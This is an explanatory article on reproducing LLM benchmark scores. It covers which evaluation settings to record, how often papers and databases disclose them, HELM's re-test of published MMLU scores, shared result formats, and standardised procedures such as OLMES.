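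Some of these problems affect newer models more. The hosting companies that Epoch AI tested were noticeably worse at serving the recent GLM-4.6 than the more established Qwen3. Some hosts rejected requests when too many arrived at once, and Epoch AI's test counted each request that still failed after retries as a wrong answer. Bugs usually get fixed in the months after a model's release, but many people compare scores in the first few days.

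The objection is strongest for finished reasoning models that answer simple questions through their developer's own service, with a high enough output token limit. Developers' GPQA-Diamond scores match independent runs, so copying them is fairly safe. Copying scores is much riskier for agents and for base models. Many RL papers start from base models, whose scores can change by more than 10 points with the evaluation set-up.

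## What to disclose, and who sets the standard

Readers can tell whether two published scores are comparable only if the evaluators disclose their settings. The list of settings is fairly short, and a harness can save most of them automatically.

### A minimum record

The table shows a record for an invented result, in which Example-8B-Instruct answers 1,153 of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions correctly (87.4%). A *commit* is a code that identifies one exact state of a set of files.

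| Field | Invented result | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model revision | Example-8B-Instruct, commit 4f1c2a9 | Developers can change the weights or tokenizer without changing the name |
| Dataset version and split | GSM8K, commit 77d0b3e, whole test split | Copies of a benchmark can contain different questions |
| Prompt and chat template | "Question:" and "Answer:" labels, the model's own template, one finished prompt saved in full | Small differences in wording or layout can change the answers |
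| Few-shot examples | 5, the first five training problems in file order, as separate turns | "5-shot" does not identify the examples or their order |
| Generation cap | 1,024 tokens | It decides which answers can finish |
| Truncation rate | 0.4% (5 answers) | It shows whether the cap could have lowered the score |
| Stop sequences | The end-of-turn token only | A badly chosen one cuts off correct answers |
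| Decoding and samples | Greedy, one answer per question | Averages and majority votes measure different things |
| Metric | Numerical match, averaged over questions | "Accuracy" can refer to several calculations |
| Extractor | Last number, ignoring commas and dollar signs | Another rule can give the same answers a different score |
| Harness and task version | lm-eval, commit 9b0e7d1, GSM8K task version 3 | Defaults change between releases |
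| Engine | vLLM 0.11.0, 16-bit numbers, one H100 GPU | Engines can alter the prompt or the choice of tokens |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 0.9 points | It shows which gaps could be due to chance |

The harness commit and task version determine the default prompt, stop sequences and extractor, but the evaluator can override all three, so the record should contain the values the run actually used.

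*Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends creating the record before the run, because one written afterwards may leave out the setting that changed the score. It also advises rejecting any record that identifies a model by a movable label such as "main", which always points to the newest version. The book does not include its own run records, so readers cannot check its measurements against them.

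### Which missing field would block a repeat?

If the record lists only "5-shot, random examples", another lab cannot reproduce the original prompt for the invented result, because about 7,500 training problems give more than $10^{19}$ possible ordered sets of five. The lab can still draw its own examples and get a useful second estimate. It could reproduce the prompt if the record also included the random seed, harness commit and dataset version.

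A missing extractor matters less if the original answers are available, because the lab can score them with several common rules and see which gives 87.4%. Without those answers, it would have to try each rule on a new run. Guessing also gets harder as more fields are missing, since four unknown settings with three plausible values each give 81 combinations, and several could produce a score near 87.4% by coincidence.

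The lab can repeat the test without knowing the truncation rate or standard error, but the truncation rate helps it check the repeat. If 12% of the new answers reach the length cap instead of the reported 0.4%, something in the set-up differs.

The standard error is easy to misuse here because it mainly reflects the choice of questions, which is the same in both runs. In tests by Pape and colleagues, correctly configured engines differed by less than 0.4 points on GSM8K. A repeat that scores 0.8 points lower therefore probably has a different setting, even though the gap is smaller than one standard error.

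Reports on commercial models often leave out the exact revision, and the developer may have withdrawn that version by the time anyone tries to repeat the test. Pape and colleagues recommend recording the provider, model identifier, date, all request settings and any version code the service returns. They advise describing the result as time-dependent if the evaluator can't keep the version constant.

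Even with a complete record, a rerun may not produce identical text, because batching and caching affect rounding. *Inference for Reasoning Models* therefore distinguishes a record that allows a rerun from a larger bundle for exact replay, which also stores the order of requests, the contents of each batch and an image of the software environment.

### How often evaluators disclose their settings

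Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 papers published at five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. They found 9,018 that ran open models locally and checked samples of the classifications by hand.

Of these papers, 2,257 gave no link to code or a project page, and only 820 of those (36%) named their inference engine. Another 6,098 linked to a GitHub repository, but 460 of the repositories were deleted, empty or contained only documentation. The repositories of 3,860 papers, or 43% of all 9,018, included a file listing the required software. This is a generous measure of disclosure, since such a file may not specify version numbers.

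Databases of scores have even larger gaps. *Evaluation Cards* examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The maximum generation length was missing from 95.6% of them and the temperature from 93.9%. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers' records contained none.

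Evaluators probably disclose more than these figures indicate. Some of the results were copied from leaderboards, so the database may omit settings that were explained in a paper's appendix.

Disclosure rates also depend on how results are counted. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related database with results from 31 harnesses and reporting formats. The company or service that ran the model is missing or unknown in 98% of individual results. When every format has equal weight, the field is filled in 27% of the time, which suggests that a few large sources account for most of the gaps. With the same equal weighting, the temperature and the cap on generation length are each present 23% of the time.

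A second measurement could reveal a problem that the record does not, but *Evaluation Cards* found results from only one party for 98.2% of pairs. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations reported the same metric, scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because the 5% threshold ignores the number of questions.

### HELM's test of published MMLU scores

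In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Mai and Liang reported that many model papers gave too little information for outsiders to recreate their MMLU prompts. Most developers did not report using an open-source harness. Gemini 1.0 Pro, for instance, scored 71.8% in Google's report but 65.22% in an outside team's test, both with five examples in the prompt.

Mai and Liang then ran 25 models on all 57 subjects with the same five examples per subject. They also used the same prompt for every model except Claude. Here are eight of the results:

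| Model | Developer's score | HELM score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 64.3% | 66.1% | +1.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.6% | 77.8% | +0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5% | 79.3% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 71.8% | 70.0% | −1.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.6% | −2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 56.6% | −3.5 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 82.4% | −4.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 73.5% | −5.0 |

Gemini's HELM score is much closer to Google's number than to the outside team's, so most of the original 6.6-point gap probably came from the outside team's set-up. When a developer's score differs from an outside team's, the developer's is not always the inflated one.

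The test also reversed some rankings. Claude 2.1 is 0.9 points ahead of Mixtral 8x22B in the developers' reports but 4.3 points behind in HELM.

All eight closed models scored lower in HELM, by 3.1 points on average, while the 17 open models averaged 0.5 points higher. Developers of closed models may have chosen more favourable prompts, but HELM's prompt may also have suited their chat models less well. Claude 3, for example, answered in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to give only a letter.

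### What recent model reports disclose

The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes Liquid AI's family of small models and has an unusually detailed appendix on evaluation. For GSM8K, it gives the dataset, five random training examples, the use of the chat template, greedy decoding and a cap of 4,096 tokens. It also lists the order in which the extractor looks for an answer: first a LaTeX box, then hash signs, then phrases such as "answer is", and finally a number near the end.

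The GSM8K entry omits the examples the researchers drew, the seed they used, the engine, the stop sequences and the truncation rate. Because the harness is internal, people outside the company can't look up these details in its code, so they could run a similar test but not reproduce the original exactly.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* starts with general rules for its scores. Gemini's scores are pass@1 unless marked otherwise, and a "single attempt" excludes majority voting. Google ran the model through its public interface with default sampling and averaged several trials on smaller benchmarks. For rival models, Google mostly used their developers' published scores.

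With these rules, readers can see how many attempts a score represents, which was hard to see in the launch comparison for the first Gemini model. But a company can change the values that "default sampling" refers to, and the general rules do not fix a prompt or an answer extractor. When a company uses rivals' published scores, the comparison also depends on settings the rivals' developers chose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* uses rivals' results at the highest reasoning setting where they were available, which at least avoids comparing the company's model with a weakened version of a rival.

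For Claude Fable 5, the technology agency Digital Applied (2026) reports similar rules: maximum reasoning effort, default sampling, an average of five trials, and rivals' scores taken from the rivals' own reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists corrections. In one, made two days after publication, Anthropic changed the stated effort level for the best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business test, from "max" to "high". Anyone repeating that result from the first version would have used the wrong setting.

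Independent evaluators can disclose settings in little space. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the provider, sampling settings, a 128,000-token cap and the effort level next to the scores, most of which have a margin of error. However, it again gives the sampling values only as "default".

### Fixed procedures and shared harnesses

One remedy is to standardise the whole procedure. OLMES, the standard by Gu and colleagues, specifies the questions, prompt, five examples, normalisation and format for ten multiple-choice benchmarks, and gives a reason for each choice. Gu and colleagues argue that other researchers often did not follow HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard because those projects had not always explained their choices.

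A fixed procedure removes most of the differences between evaluators and lets a paper describe its settings in one line. But OLMES covers only multiple-choice questions and focuses on base models, so it has no rules for the invented GSM8K result.

OLMES also saves computation by using 1,000 questions each from most of the larger benchmarks. Gu and colleagues argue that differences in prompts usually matter more than the lost precision. That is reasonable when comparing papers that use different prompts, but it doesn't apply when they all use OLMES. On HellaSwag, using 1,000 of the 10,042 questions raises the standard error at 80% accuracy from 0.4 to 1.3 points. Every model gets the same 1,000 questions, so comparing models question by question recovers some of the precision.

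People may also tune models to a fixed procedure once it is popular. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, down to the separators in particular versions of lm-eval.

lm-eval takes a more flexible approach. Each task has default settings, and users can change them in a configuration file. That file and the harness version are enough to share most of a set-up, and Biderman and colleagues say that naming the task and version has become the usual way to report results.

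This makes disclosure easy and lets researchers study other settings. But two people who both report "lm-eval" may have changed different defaults, and the task and version do not identify the engine or hardware. Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the exact evaluation code or, if that is impossible, the full prompts and methods. They also warn against describing a method only by citing an earlier paper, which may leave out important details.

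### Releasing the answers

An evaluator can also publish every prompt and answer, as Mai and Liang did for HELM's MMLU tests. Other researchers can then try a different extractor, count truncated answers or compare two models question by question without running the models again.

Batzner and colleagues tested how much such files reveal. They ran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared each score with HELM's published result for the same question. Three of the differences had identifiable sources:

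| Benchmark | What differed |
|---|---|
| Entity matching | The two runs used different questions, because a change in data-processing software had altered the order of the rows |
| Synthetic reasoning | HELM's files contained empty answers from the Pythia models, which scored zero, while the new run produced text |
| WikiFact | About 92% of the scores agreed, which is consistent with random sampling |

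The overall scores could not have distinguished these cases, because an empty answer and a wrong answer both count as zero, and two different sets of questions can produce similar averages.

However, saved answers can show that two runs differ without showing why. Batzner and colleagues could not always find the cause when details of how the model was run were missing.

### Common formats for results

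Published answers are hard to combine if every harness stores them differently. In February 2026, a research group called the EvalEval Coalition launched Every Eval Ever, which provides a shared format for scores and settings, with an optional file for individual answers. Its software can convert results from HELM, lm-eval and Inspect AI, and by May its database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

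The format also records exactly what a metric means. *Perplexity*, for example, measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower values are better. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the total prediction error, then

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\mathcal{L}/N},$$

where $N$ can be the number of tokens or the number of words. Batzner and colleagues give 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word for the same Llama 2 7B model and text. Without the unit, the second result looks much worse.

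The database keeps conflicting results, so it includes both 2023 MMLU scores for LLaMA-65B, along with their sources. It also accepts incomplete records. The six top-level fields that the schema on Hugging Face requires include the source, the model and the results, but not the generation settings.

Accepting incomplete records avoids having to reject most existing results, as a strict format would. However, a valid record may still be too incomplete for anyone to repeat the test. *Evaluation Cards* builds on the database by showing readers which settings are missing, but it gives no grades and sets no pass mark.

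Several formats now exist. OpenEval organises results around individual questions. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* requires only a question number and a score for each question, which is enough for a paired comparison but not for re-scoring the answers. Converters can translate between formats, but they can't supply settings missing from the original.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to show a score on a model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record. The link is useful because most people see the score first and are unlikely to search a separate database for the settings.

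### Common or model-specific settings

Using one procedure for every model can put some of them at a disadvantage. Claude 2's interface rejected HELM's standard prompt because the prompt lacked the required "Human" and "Assistant" labels, so HELM could not test the model with exactly the same text as the others.

Liquid AI also adapted its prompts, giving Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 extra instructions on GSM8K to improve their scores. This was generous to its competitors, but it meant the company decided how much help each model received.

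*Inference for Reasoning Models* distinguishes between comparing models with a common prompt and comparing them with each model's own template. The first shows how the models respond to the same text, while the second is closer to how people use them. Both are legitimate if the evaluator labels them clearly.

Model-specific settings can inflate a score if the evaluator tries several and keeps the best result. Suppose someone tries ten equally good prompts, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average, which gives the model an advantage over a rival tested with only one prompt.

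In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) studied an automatic search for better settings for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on ageing research. The search began with a tight limit on reasoning and found that asking the model again with reasoning switched off raised the score, including on new questions.

Later checks showed that the initial set-up had produced no readable answers to any of 556 questions. Switching reasoning off from the start worked about as well and used less than half the tokens. The software had also been sending the model the correct answers as part of the conversation. Every run contained this fault, so repeating the test did not expose it. Inspecting the inputs revealed it, which is a good reason to save complete prompts.

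In a later experiment, settings found by search raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about ageing from 20.3% to about 54%, but always giving the same answer would have scored 53.9%. The search fixed a problem with the initial set-up but did not show that the model could answer the questions.

These results support taking the same precautions as when choosing an agent's scaffold, and also reporting how many settings the evaluator tried and the score from always giving the most common answer. They don't show that all tuning is worthless, because they cover a few models on specialised tasks.

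The best default is to publish a score with common settings and, if those settings clearly don't suit a model, a second score with adapted ones. If only the adapted score appears, readers cannot tell how much the adaptation contributed to it.

### Could disclosure contaminate a benchmark?

Published prompts can end up in training data, and developers can train models to fit a known format. For GSM8K, publishing the template adds little risk because the questions and solutions are already public. Publishing thousands of new worked answers adds more risk because a model could learn from them.

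The concern is stronger for private tests. An evaluator can still publish the template, settings and few-shot examples while withholding the questions. A *hash*, a short code calculated from a file, can show whether two labs used the same questions without revealing them. An outsider can't repeat the test from a hash, so a trusted auditor would need access to the questions.

Contamination is a reason to restrict access to some questions and answers, but not to hide the generation cap, the extractor or the engine version.

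### When a lab prefers its own harness

Liquid AI says it built an internal harness because open-source extractors may miss correct answers. *Learning to Look* (2026), a paper on image understanding, reports an example. A model scored 8.9% on MMMU, a test that combines images and text, with a public harness's default extractor. When the researchers applied a new, fixed set of rules to the saved outputs, the score rose to 55.1%, a net gain of about 196 correct answers on 425 questions.

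However, researchers can publish the rules of a better extractor. *Learning to Look* lists its rules in order and applies the same ones to every model. It does not report the share of wrong answers that the new rules accept, but another researcher could measure this with the rules and the saved outputs.

Liquid AI's GSM8K scoring shows why the code matters. Its harness calculates a strict score and a loose one that looks for a matching substring. Depending on the code, a substring match might accept 180 when the answer is 18. The company used the loose score because Gemma 3 did badly under the strict one. For GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, it used only strict matching, so its scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

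Publishing both GSM8K scores would show how much the choice matters. A lab that cannot release its whole harness could still release its extractor and the saved answers, so that outsiders could check the claim that the extractor pulls out answers more accurately.

### Who can require a record?

Developers have little incentive to disclose settings that make a rival look better. Biderman and colleagues describe evaluations as advertisements as well as scorecards, and note that independent researchers often have to pay for access to the models they test. They call for shared reporting standards but do not say who should enforce them.

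Leaderboards are well placed to set a disclosure standard because they can refuse to list a score without a complete record. Pape and colleagues recommend that leaderboards name the engine and, where possible, test with a second one and publish the difference. Conferences could set a similar condition for papers, although reviewers would need a quick way to check it.

Harness developers can make compliance easier by saving the record automatically. lm-eval already reports standard errors by default, a feature its maintainers added because few people calculated them themselves. Harnesses could record the finished prompt, the truncation rate and the engine version in the same way. Closed models would still be harder to check, because only their developers know which version answered each request.
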